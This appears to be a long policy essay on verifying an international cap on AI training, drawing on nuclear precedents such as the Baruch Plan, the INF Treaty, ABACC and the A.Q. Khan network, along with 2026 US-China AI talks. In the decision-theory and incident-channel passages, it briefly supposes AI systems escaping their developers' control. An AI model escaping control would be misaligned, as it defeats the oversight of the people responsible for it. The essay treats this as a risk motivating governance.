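| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 102 | 11 |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That would put the ratio for a six-month lead between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affected every model equally would not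 change the ratio, but a threefold gap between two particular models is not much larger than the uncertainty about each one.

METR's newest figures give the best public models a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A rival six months behind would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours. It could still get a 27-hour task done by dividing it into parts or giving it to a skilled person. The leader therefore gains speed and saves money, which are real but familiar advantages. The lead would be closer to a monopoly in work where speed decides the result, such as finding a flaw in a rival's software before the rival repairs it, or in tasks that people could not do however long they had.

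Task length also leaves out much of what makes a state powerful. According to Newsroom America's summary of the METR results, models designed new tests for AI systems in one exercise, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are strongest where a computer can check the answer, but a government planning a war or a weapons programme often finds out whether it was right only years later. The table therefore can't show that a state with a threefold lead in task length would be three times as powerful, or that it could coerce anyone.

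It does show how fast an unopposed lead could grow. Under a treaty that freezes training, states that obey would stay where they are, while a cheater that kept up the recent pace would be ahead by a factor of three after six months and ten after a year. These figures are close to an upper bound, because a secret project would need many chips and repeated large runs to match the pace of the whole industry. Still, they are a reason to detect cheating quickly whether or not there is a threshold, since each month that inspectors take raises the ratio between the cheater and the other states by about a fifth.

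Faster progress at the frontier also shortens the time lead from a single breach. By the earlier estimate, a run with 100 times the permitted compute gave a lead of about 17 months at the pace of progress up to 2025. If the whole field now progresses twice as fast, the same run would give a lead about half as long. The cheater's model would be just as far ahead in capability, but its rivals could close the gap sooner once they resumed training.

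### Setting a limit on a smooth curve

If risk rises smoothly with training compute, negotiators have to choose where a treaty sets its limit. A training run of 1.01 × 10^24 operations is about as dangerous as one of 0.99 × 10^24, but MIRI's draft would ban the first and allow the second with monitoring. Wherever the limit is set, the easiest violations will be just over it, and each will look too small to justify a crisis.

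Uranium enrichment has the same problem. Levite and Dalton note that uranium enriched beyond 20% has few legitimate peaceful uses, yet no treaty forbids enriching it that far. Iran went from 20% to 60% over the years, and no single step was obviously the one that others had to stop.

A larger AI breach gives the cheater more to gain, so an agreement needs a higher chance of detecting it. The table below uses the earlier estimate that tenfold more compute is worth about eight and a half months of progress. It applies the deterrence formula, p > G / (G + L), with a loss of 10 for a cheater who is caught. The third column assumes that each month of lead is worth 1 to the cheater. The last column assumes that the gain starts at zero and roughly doubles with every four months of lead (2^(months / 4) − 1). Both assumptions are illustrative.

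| Size of run compared with the limit | Lead gained | Detection needed if the gain rises steadily | Detection needed if the gain rises steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 11 days | 3% | 1% |
| 2 times | 2.6 months | 20% | 5% |
| 10 times | 8.5 months | 46% | 25% |
| 100 times | 17 months | 63% | 64% |
| 1,000 times | 26 months | 72% | 89% |

On the steep curve, inspectors can miss almost every small breach but must catch nearly all of the largest ones. The same treaty would need something like Nitze's standard for runs just over the limit and something like the IAEA's for runs a thousand times over it, although the curve has no step. The agreement could set higher detection goals for larger runs. Inspectors would find these goals easier to meet than a single strict one, since a larger run needs more chips or more time and leaves more evidence.

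Small breaches would still add up. If a state went 10% over the limit without a response, then made each run 10% larger than the last, its 25th run would be more than ten times the original limit. Inspectors would therefore have to compare each run with the limit in the treaty, and governments would need an agreed response to minor violations, even if it were only a formal complaint.

Hymans argues that states respect the line at a first nuclear test partly because everyone has recognised it for decades, and he expects confusion if anyone moves it by decree. A compute limit could become similarly well recognised, especially if it were a round number. But if governments have to lower it every year or two because training methods improve, it won't have decades to become established, and each revision will give the parties a new chance to argue.

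### Where the comparison with a first bomb holds

The comparison is strongest for a strict cap that keeps legal models far behind what a hidden cluster could train. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, a state that secretly trained a model with 10^27 would have one that nobody else could match without a large training run of their own. Such a run takes weeks. If the cheater crossed a threshold in that time, by speeding up its AI research or finding a rival's submarines, others might never catch up. Horowitz and Kahn's concession about superintelligence covers faster AI research, but a model could make either advance possible without surpassing people in every field.

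The comparison with first possession is weakest when an agreement only requires states to declare their runs, when a breach of a cap is small, or when a state could use its advantage only after years of visible construction. In these cases, a covert run is more like one of Nitze's hidden missiles.

Nobody has located a threshold, so governments may not know whether AI has a moment of first possession and would have to act on what they believe. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants when Iran had no bomb, and a government convinced that AI has such a moment might do the same to a suspect data centre.

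## Whether nonproliferation rules can bind rivals of equal standing

Critics of the nonproliferation comparison point out that strong states designed the nuclear rules to restrain weaker ones, while an AI agreement would have to restrain the two strongest. Iran had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with when its enrichment plants were struck, but anyone who bombed an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war.

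### A treaty with two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from giving bombs to anyone or helping others make them, but its ban on acquiring bombs and its safeguards bind only the other members. IAEA inspectors therefore check whether 8 kg of plutonium has gone missing in Japan, but the treaty gives them no right to do the same in the United States.

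The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nonproliferation Treaty together. In August 1967, while American troops in Vietnam were fighting an army that Moscow supplied, the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, above all West Germany, and the treaty did not require either to give up any warheads. Their cooperation is good evidence that enemies can agree to restrain others, but not that they would accept the same restraint themselves.

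West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would learn their companies' industrial secrets while American and Soviet companies kept theirs. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to inspection as well, and all five nuclear-weapon states eventually made similar offers. Each state chooses which plants to offer. The IAEA inspects only a few of them, since it has little reason to monitor plutonium that a state may lawfully turn into bombs. India never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, attacked the arrangement as "nuclear apartheid".

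The objection is incomplete because the treaty also binds many states that are each other's equals. Japan and South Korea accept the same inspections, and each gets some assurance about the other. The treaty has two classes of members because five states already had the bomb when it was signed. No state has superintelligence, so a ban on it could apply to everyone from the start. This reply does not help much with an ordinary cap on training, because American and Chinese companies already train frontier models and would have to stop.

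### The offer of 1946

In 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, the United States offered to give up its own. That March, a panel of advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had reported that inspecting national nuclear plants would never be reliable enough. The panel proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Inspectors could then treat any such plant in a government's hands as a violation, without having to work out what the government meant to do with it. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that violators should face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

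The plan failed largely because of the order of its steps. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would dispose of them only once the control system was working. Before that, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and end its own weapons programme. If the plan then collapsed, only the Americans would know how to build a bomb. Five days after the plan was presented, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would destroy their bombs within three months of a ban taking effect, and the controls would come later. The Americans would have given up their lead in return for a promise that nobody could check.

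A UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan stalled in the Security Council, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949. Historians still argue about whether either government expected the other to agree.

A cap on AI training would raise the same sequencing problem as the Baruch Plan. If both countries have to declare their chips before either stops training, the one with the better model keeps its advantage in the meantime. If training stops first, neither can tell whether the other has stopped. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which was behind, refused the plan because it expected to catch up within a few years and the plan would have frozen the gap.

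### A total ban between equals

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States accepted a total ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, leaving both with none. The zero limit helped inspectors because any such missile they found was a violation, so they did not have to keep a count.

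Each country also let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk mattered because it still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20.

The treaty therefore shows that equals can ban a weapon outright and admit inspectors, but not that they will accept the single-bomb standard. American officials worried about hidden missiles only if there were 50 or more, partly because both sides kept long-range missiles that could hit the same targets. A state that gave up frontier training would have no such substitute.

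Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and years of talks did not resolve the dispute. In early 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials now counted nearly 100 of the missiles, about twice the number that had once seemed significant. The United States had no way to force Russia to destroy them, and it left the treaty that August.

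Washington also complained that the treaty did nothing to restrain China. The admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. An agreement between two rivals loses value as a third grows stronger. American and Chinese limits on AI would have the same weakness if a company elsewhere could catch up.

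### Neighbours who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina are the closest example of rivals accepting the single-bomb standard from each other. Both refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory, and both built enrichment plants outside safeguards. Argentina announced its plant in 1983 and Brazil in 1987, and their presidents then toured each other's formerly secret sites.

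In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. That December both countries also signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so the IAEA's usual significant quantities apply. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

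The arrangement has held for 35 years, with some friction over secrecy. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant and would not let IAEA inspectors look behind them. A settlement within the year gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves, but not of the centrifuges. Neither country has adopted the Additional Protocol, so inspectors have narrower rights to search for undeclared sites there than in most countries. ABACC is good evidence that rivals can apply the single-bomb goal to declared material, but much weaker evidence that they can detect hidden plants.

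Several things made the bargain easier than one between Washington and Beijing would be. Neither country had a bomb, so each gave up only the option of building one. New civilian presidents wanted control over programmes that their armed forces had run. The two countries had settled a long quarrel over a river dam in 1979 and had not fought each other since the nineteenth century. They stood to gain more from trade and foreign technology than from winning a nuclear race.

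### One-bomb goals for states with thousands of bombs

Diplomats have also debated whether the single-bomb goal makes sense for states with large arsenals. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a fissile material cutoff treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would bind the nuclear-armed states, and the mandate required it to be "non-discriminatory" and "effectively verifiable".

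Negotiations on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons have never properly begun. Pakistan has blocked them since 2009, because a ban on new production would leave India with the larger stock. The Bush administration decided in 2004 that effective verification was not achievable, and two years later it proposed a text with no international inspections. President Obama reversed that position in 2009, but by then the Conference on Disarmament was deadlocked.

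The case for a looser goal is that one more warhead hardly matters to a state with thousands. A looser goal would also spare inspectors a great deal of work at old military plants that were not designed for inspection. Existing stocks are another reason, since the American plutonium accounts have a gap of 2.8 tons, and a state with a gap like that that wanted to cheat would use old unaccounted-for plutonium before secretly making another 8 kg.

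Suppose inspectors had to detect only a violation large enough to add 1% to an arsenal. The table is based on rounded 2025 estimates of military stockpiles from the Federation of American Scientists and 8 kg of plutonium per bomb.

| State | Warheads | Bombs that inspectors could miss | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,300 | 43 | 344 kg |
| United States | 3,700 | 37 | 296 kg |
| China | 600 | 6 | 48 kg |
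| India | 180 | 1.8 | 14 kg |
| Pakistan | 170 | 1.7 | 14 kg |
| Israel | 90 | 0.9 | 7 kg |

A yearly material balance at a reprocessing plant as large as Japan's Rokkasho, which could reveal a loss of about 263 kg, would be good enough in Russia or the United States but far too coarse in the other four. Israel would face a slightly stricter goal than Japan does now. States without nuclear weapons, which have been subject to the 8 kg rule for half a century, would see inspectors apply looser goals in the countries with the largest stockpiles. Many supporters of a cutoff treaty therefore prefer a single standard. In 2009 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, published a draft treaty that would have the IAEA verify compliance everywhere.

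A percentage tolerance would favour the leader in AI as well. If one country had 200 million AI chips and its rival had 50 million, a 1% tolerance would let the first hide 2 million and the second 500,000. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, the larger hidden cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a day and a half, and the smaller one in almost six days. A tolerance set at a fixed number of chips would let both hide the same amount, but the country with 200 million would have to account for its chips four times as precisely.

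### What AI proposals ask of the two leaders

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, keep the treaty's two classes. They apply nonproliferation to terrorists and rogue states. Governments would keep dangerous AI from them by tracking chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. Great powers would deter each other. If one of them sought dominance through a huge AI project, rivals would sabotage it, first by degrading training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

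Their plan needs no treaty between equals, which makes it easier to start than the others, but it still needs timely detection. A state can sabotage only a project it knows about, so a covert run would defeat this kind of deterrence just as it would defeat an inspected cap, and spies would have to find the run without an inspector's right to enter facilities. False alarms would also do more harm. In the earlier example, most alarms concerned an honest state, so a government that answered every alarm with sabotage would mostly be attacking states that had done nothing wrong.

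MIRI's draft treaty would impose the same ban on everyone, including the United States and China, which would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues reason that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other countries would join for security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.

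The agreement would still be unequal in its governance. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs it, and could add others later. Against outsiders, the coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. The two countries would therefore keep the privilege of judging, as the five permanent members of the Security Council do, but would not be exempt from the rules. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks.

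Plan A allows training to continue slowly. In the version described by Astral Codex Ten, each government would move its chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. The monitoring equipment for these sites would take a year or two to get ready. Auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips go to the licensed sites. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified, without a global regulator. The equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first, then add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

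Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post sympathetic to the plan, describes it as an arms control deal at its most basic. The plan's tolerance for a small hidden share of chips fits that description. Its reciprocal access is closer to ABACC and would go further than anything the superpowers allowed. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (Axios' *First look*).

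Inspectors would go deeper still under a proposal from August 2026. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja suggest placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use but could not change anything. They could question staff and walk through data centres. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI systems could search them for signs of a violation. (Hendrycks suggested the idea, though his own strategy relies on deterrence between the same two states.)

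Human inspectors could enforce rules that chip monitors can't, such as a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research by themselves, or a list of permitted subjects for further training of existing models. Inspections could also start before tamper-proof monitoring devices are ready. Choussat and Khoja accept that companies would lose secrets, but argue that they already lose them through publications, espionage and staff who change jobs.

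Their precedent is that Russian and American inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads, but this supports less than they claim. New START allowed 18 visits a year, on which inspectors counted objects on top of a missile, and the host could cover those objects to hide their shape. Neither government let the other's inspectors read the mail at its weapons laboratories, which is roughly what the proposal asks of AI companies, some of which also work for the armed forces. Coe and Vaynman's finding that access which reveals too much can rule out a deal applies directly to this proposal.

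### Why a state in the lead would sign

Choussat and Khoja think China would have a strong incentive to accept if the United States slowed down and offered mutual inspections. They say less about why the United States would make the offer. As Daley notes, even the milder bargain in which states only declare their training runs offers little to a leader that expects a lasting monopoly. That bargain also works only if both states expect development to continue and think being caught by surprise would harm them more than secrecy would help them.

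The leader's choice can be put as a rough sum. Let q be the chance it gives itself of winning a lasting monopoly, W the value of winning and C the cost of losing the race. Racing is then worth:

q × W − (1 − q) × C

The leader signs only if the agreement is worth more to it than continuing to compete. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth −20 and the agreement is worth 10. The leader should refuse if it thinks its chance of winning is above 25%. Two rivals could each put their own chance at 30%, without either being overconfident, and both would refuse.

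Many supporters of a cap think the winner might lose control of what it built. That possibility changes the calculation a great deal. The last two columns below assume that the winner has a 5% or 10% chance of suffering a loss of 1,000, and that the agreement would prevent that loss.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing, no loss of control | 5% risk of losing control | 10% risk of losing control |
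|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −14 | −19 |
| 25% | 10 | −4 | −18 |
| 50% | 40 | 13 | −15 |
| 75% | 70 | 29 | −13 |

At a 10% risk, no leader should race, however confident it is, because the expected value of winning is negative. Scher and colleagues argue from a risk of about this size. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern explains why people who agree about verification disagree about whether a treaty is possible. A government that worries mainly about its rival will judge a race by the second column, and one that worries mainly about the technology will judge it by the last.

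This weakens the first-bomb argument, because a leader who believes that AI can bring a decisive advantage, and doesn't fear losing control of it, has the least reason to sign an agreement. A leader would accept the strict standard only if it doubted that it would win or feared the consequences of winning.

Readers of Plan A have raised the opposite worry, that the trailing state would sign in bad faith. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by joining and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the deal would slow American progress. But China would get that slowdown even if it complied, so this gives it a reason to sign but no extra reason to cheat. The slowdown might still deter the United States from signing. The AI Futures Project's response is that a covert effort would have less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario.

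In another exchange, under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, participants discussed a proposal to keep AI research secret but let Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories. If either laboratory found a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on few chips, both governments would learn of it, and each could use it secretly. One participant pointed out that the deal would survive only if each government was frightened enough not to use the method even when sure that nobody would notice. Inspection does not create that fear. Friedman makes a similar complaint about Plan A as a whole, that verification does not explain why either state would keep accepting the deal as its relative power changed.

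### Who would punish a great power

The IAEA relies on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto, to punish a breach. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Baruch saw the difficulty in 1946 and demanded an exception to the veto, one of the terms Moscow would not accept.

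Other institutions have done little better. Britain blamed Russia for a 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which breached the Chemical Weapons Convention. Western governments expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, and in 2023 Russia lost its seat on the executive council of the body that enforces the convention, but none of these measures affected Russia's ability to make the nerve agent.

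Great powers therefore have to enforce an agreement against each other. Daley suggests they agree beforehand on a series of steps, such as tightening inspections and then suspending access to each other's markets. Choussat and Khoja rely on export controls, cyberattacks on training runs and sabotage of key chip suppliers if a state refuses or expels inspectors. A state can threaten to cut off only what it still supplies. The United States already denies China its best AI chips, so it can't use that as a penalty for cheating unless it first agrees to sell some.

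As a last resort, the compliant state can end the agreement and resume training. The cheater then loses whatever benefit it got from the agreement. Brazil or Argentina would have lost a great deal. A state that believes it would win an open race may lose nothing, in which case no probability of detection would deter it. So how well enforcement works also depends on motive, and an agreement between equals has to remain worth keeping for both of them after they sign.

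### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit or inspect anything. They last held official talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap of more than two years that followed remarkable and argued for practical cooperation alongside competition (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on AI protocols among the visit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter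 AI Safety in China (*China-US launch AI dialogue*).

Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The White House also said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text still says "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that quotes both.

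Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, and analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

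In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. This precedent belongs to neither tradition of verification, and it involved no inspections because each side had its own reasons to send the warning. An AI incident channel could work the same way for a model that escaped its developer's control. It would not help against a covert training run, which the state responsible would not report.

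Both governments have been explicit about the limits of their dialogue. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, an attitude close to the one Daley expects of a leader.

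In November Bessent said the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests would be a useful first step, because a rule about declared models needs an agreed way to measure them. A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

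Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement applies equally to both countries, but neither has described a way to check it, and it is hard to see how inspectors could tell from outside whether a person or a program had chosen a target. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

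*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

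American policy thus treats China as a peer in the dialogue, but uses chip export controls to keep it from acquiring the technology, much as nuclear suppliers restrict their exports. China has promised nothing in return for these controls, whereas states without nuclear weapons at least got access to civilian reactors in exchange for promising not to acquire weapons. A cap that left the chip controls in place would ask Beijing to accept a freeze while it was behind, as the Baruch Plan asked of Moscow.

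An agreement would also need officials to run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the new talks, argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs are the main unfinished business between them.

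## The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of frontier models

A limit that Washington and Beijing both respected would not stop other states from getting frontier models by theft, purchase or download. Horowitz and Kahn give this as another reason to reject the nonproliferation model. In their AI Frontiers essay, they describe the nuclear rules as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and they argue that AI has no such input. But the nuclear cartel's control was incomplete too. From the late 1980s until 2003, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan and his associates sold uranium enrichment equipment to states that the cartel's members would have refused to supply.

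### From a Dutch enrichment plant to Libya

In the early 1970s Khan worked at Almelo in the Netherlands, where Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, enriched uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975. Four years later the *Washington Post* reported that he had taken "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant" (Mian, 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). Pakistan had started a weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and Khan soon ran its enrichment work. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) dates Pakistan's first highly enriched uranium to 1985 or 1986, about ten years after his return.

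The list of subcontractors was valuable because Pakistan could not make every part itself. Khan built a network of buyers, engineers and front companies to get parts from Western firms, and by the late 1980s he was using the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* attributes the sales to money, pan-Islamic feeling and resentment of Western controls. Khan offered two centrifuges, the P-1 and the P-2. The P-1 had an aluminium rotor. The P-2 had a stronger steel rotor that spun faster, which gave it about twice the enrichment capacity.

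Iran became the network's first major customer in 1987. In the mid-1990s it received about 500 P-1 centrifuges, which could make roughly a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. Khan also offered Iraq centrifuges and a bomb design in late 1990, shortly after it invaded Kuwait. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, since Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample first.

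North Korea seems to have traded missiles to Pakistan for centrifuge technology. Pakistan was short of foreign currency and wanted missiles that could reach deep into India. North Korea had frozen its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States and wanted another route to a bomb. Braun and Chyba describe this barter, though much of their evidence came from unnamed officials. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme, but in 2010 it showed one to visiting American scientists.

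Libya was the most ambitious customer. It is also the best documented, because it later gave the IAEA broad access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces Libya's dealings with Khan to January 1984, when Libya turned down his offer because it lacked the scientists and industry to use what he was selling. Around 1990 it bought drawings and parts, and decided that it had overpaid. It tried again in 1995 and received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges in 1997, with parts for 200 more. It took Libyan technicians until October 2000 to get one centrifuge working. Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2 centrifuges, and later 10,000.

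Libya ordered about 10,000 centrifuges, each with about 100 parts, so the order came to about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the finished plant could have supplied about ten bombs a year. A factory in Malaysia made 15% of the parts. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges. Much of this equipment went through Dubai. The IAEA names 13 countries where companies or individuals made or shipped goods for Libya. Many of the manufacturers did not know what they were working on.

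Nobody outside Pakistan has established how much its government knew. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), David Albright, who runs a Washington institute that studies nuclear programmes, concluded that officials above Khan had to some degree approved or supported the transfers to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reported that Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and that President Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. Khan later withdrew the confession. Pakistan relayed the IAEA's written questions to him but refused to let the agency question him in person, and he died in 2021.

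### The ship and the files

American intelligence agencies had followed Khan for more than two decades, but the Arms Control Association complains that Washington did little to break up his network because it put short-term relations with Pakistan first. By 2000 American and British agents had penetrated the network. Bush (2004) described in *Remarks at the National Defense University* how they identified a shipment of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory, followed it to Dubai and watched workers load it onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya and took it to the Italian port of Taranto. They found parts for several thousand centrifuges in containers that the ship's papers listed as used machinery.

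The search began with excellent intelligence but still missed part of the cargo. Braun and Chyba note that the same ship also carried Turkish motors and electrical parts, which came to light only when it docked in Tripoli the following March.

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure put pressure on Libya, but it was not the only cause. Libya had approached Britain in March, seven months before the seizure, after years of sanctions. It never enriched any uranium, and the centrifuge parts it received did not include the P-2's rotors, which are the hardest to make.

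Libya then gave inspectors more access than its agreements required, but its first account was incomplete. The four-page history it handed over in December 2003 left out its contacts with Khan before 1995. The IAEA learned of them in early 2007 from members of the network. Inspectors could not fully reconstruct some parts of the programme because Libya had lost or never kept the records. An AI inspectorate that arrived after a covert project had closed should expect similar gaps, even if the state cooperated.

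Libya also handed over drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon. They included handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts and described a warhead of about 500 kg that China had tested on a missile. The design had apparently passed from China to Pakistan in the early 1980s and from Khan's network to Libya about twenty years later.

Other weapon designs turned up as computer files. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data from three members of the Tinner family, engineers who had worked with Khan. Albright (2008) reported in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that the data included weapon designs that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one found in Libya. The Swiss government later destroyed the evidence. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, investigators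 reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities.

The IAEA's 2008 report called it a serious concern that so much of the network's information existed in electronic form. *Nuclear Black Markets*, testimony to the US Congress in 2007, explained that Khan had sold his technology in packages of equipment and documents, often digitised, and that nobody knew who still had them. It also noted that the designs had not appeared on the internet. Governments could seize centrifuges, count them and fly them to the United States, but they could not show that they had found every copy of a file.

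### Proliferation from one buyer to the next

Scholars call it secondary proliferation when a state or its insiders pass on nuclear technology that they acquired from someone else. Braun and Chyba use the term "second-tier" and distinguish it from first-tier proliferation by the supplier. First-tier proliferation starts in countries that belong to the exporters' groups, above all the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will not sell. Khan's departure from Almelo with Urenco's secrets was a first-tier leak. His sales to Libya were second-tier because they started in Pakistan, which had never joined the group or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

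Braun and Chyba feared that states like these would form "proliferation rings". Pakistan had centrifuges, North Korea had missiles, and each needed what the other had. As more developing countries learned to make precision parts, they could supply one another and stop buying from the original exporters, which would leave export controls with nothing to restrict.

Rings would also save time. Pakistan took about 13 years from the start of its programme to its first highly enriched uranium. Braun and Chyba cite an American intelligence estimate that suggested North Korea would need about half the time that others had taken. VOA reported that George Tenet, the CIA's director, said the network was "shaving years off" several countries' programmes. Libya's experience is a reason for caution about such estimates, since it dealt with Khan on and off for almost twenty years and produced nothing.

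Proliferation rings have not spread as Braun and Chyba feared they might. The State Department imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies and said it believed the network no longer operated (*Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities*, 2009). Albright has suggested that a network of this size is hard to organise and therefore rare. Khan's network needed a million parts, dozens of companies and a man with inside knowledge of centrifuges, none of which a network that passed on model files would need.

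### Two responses and their limits

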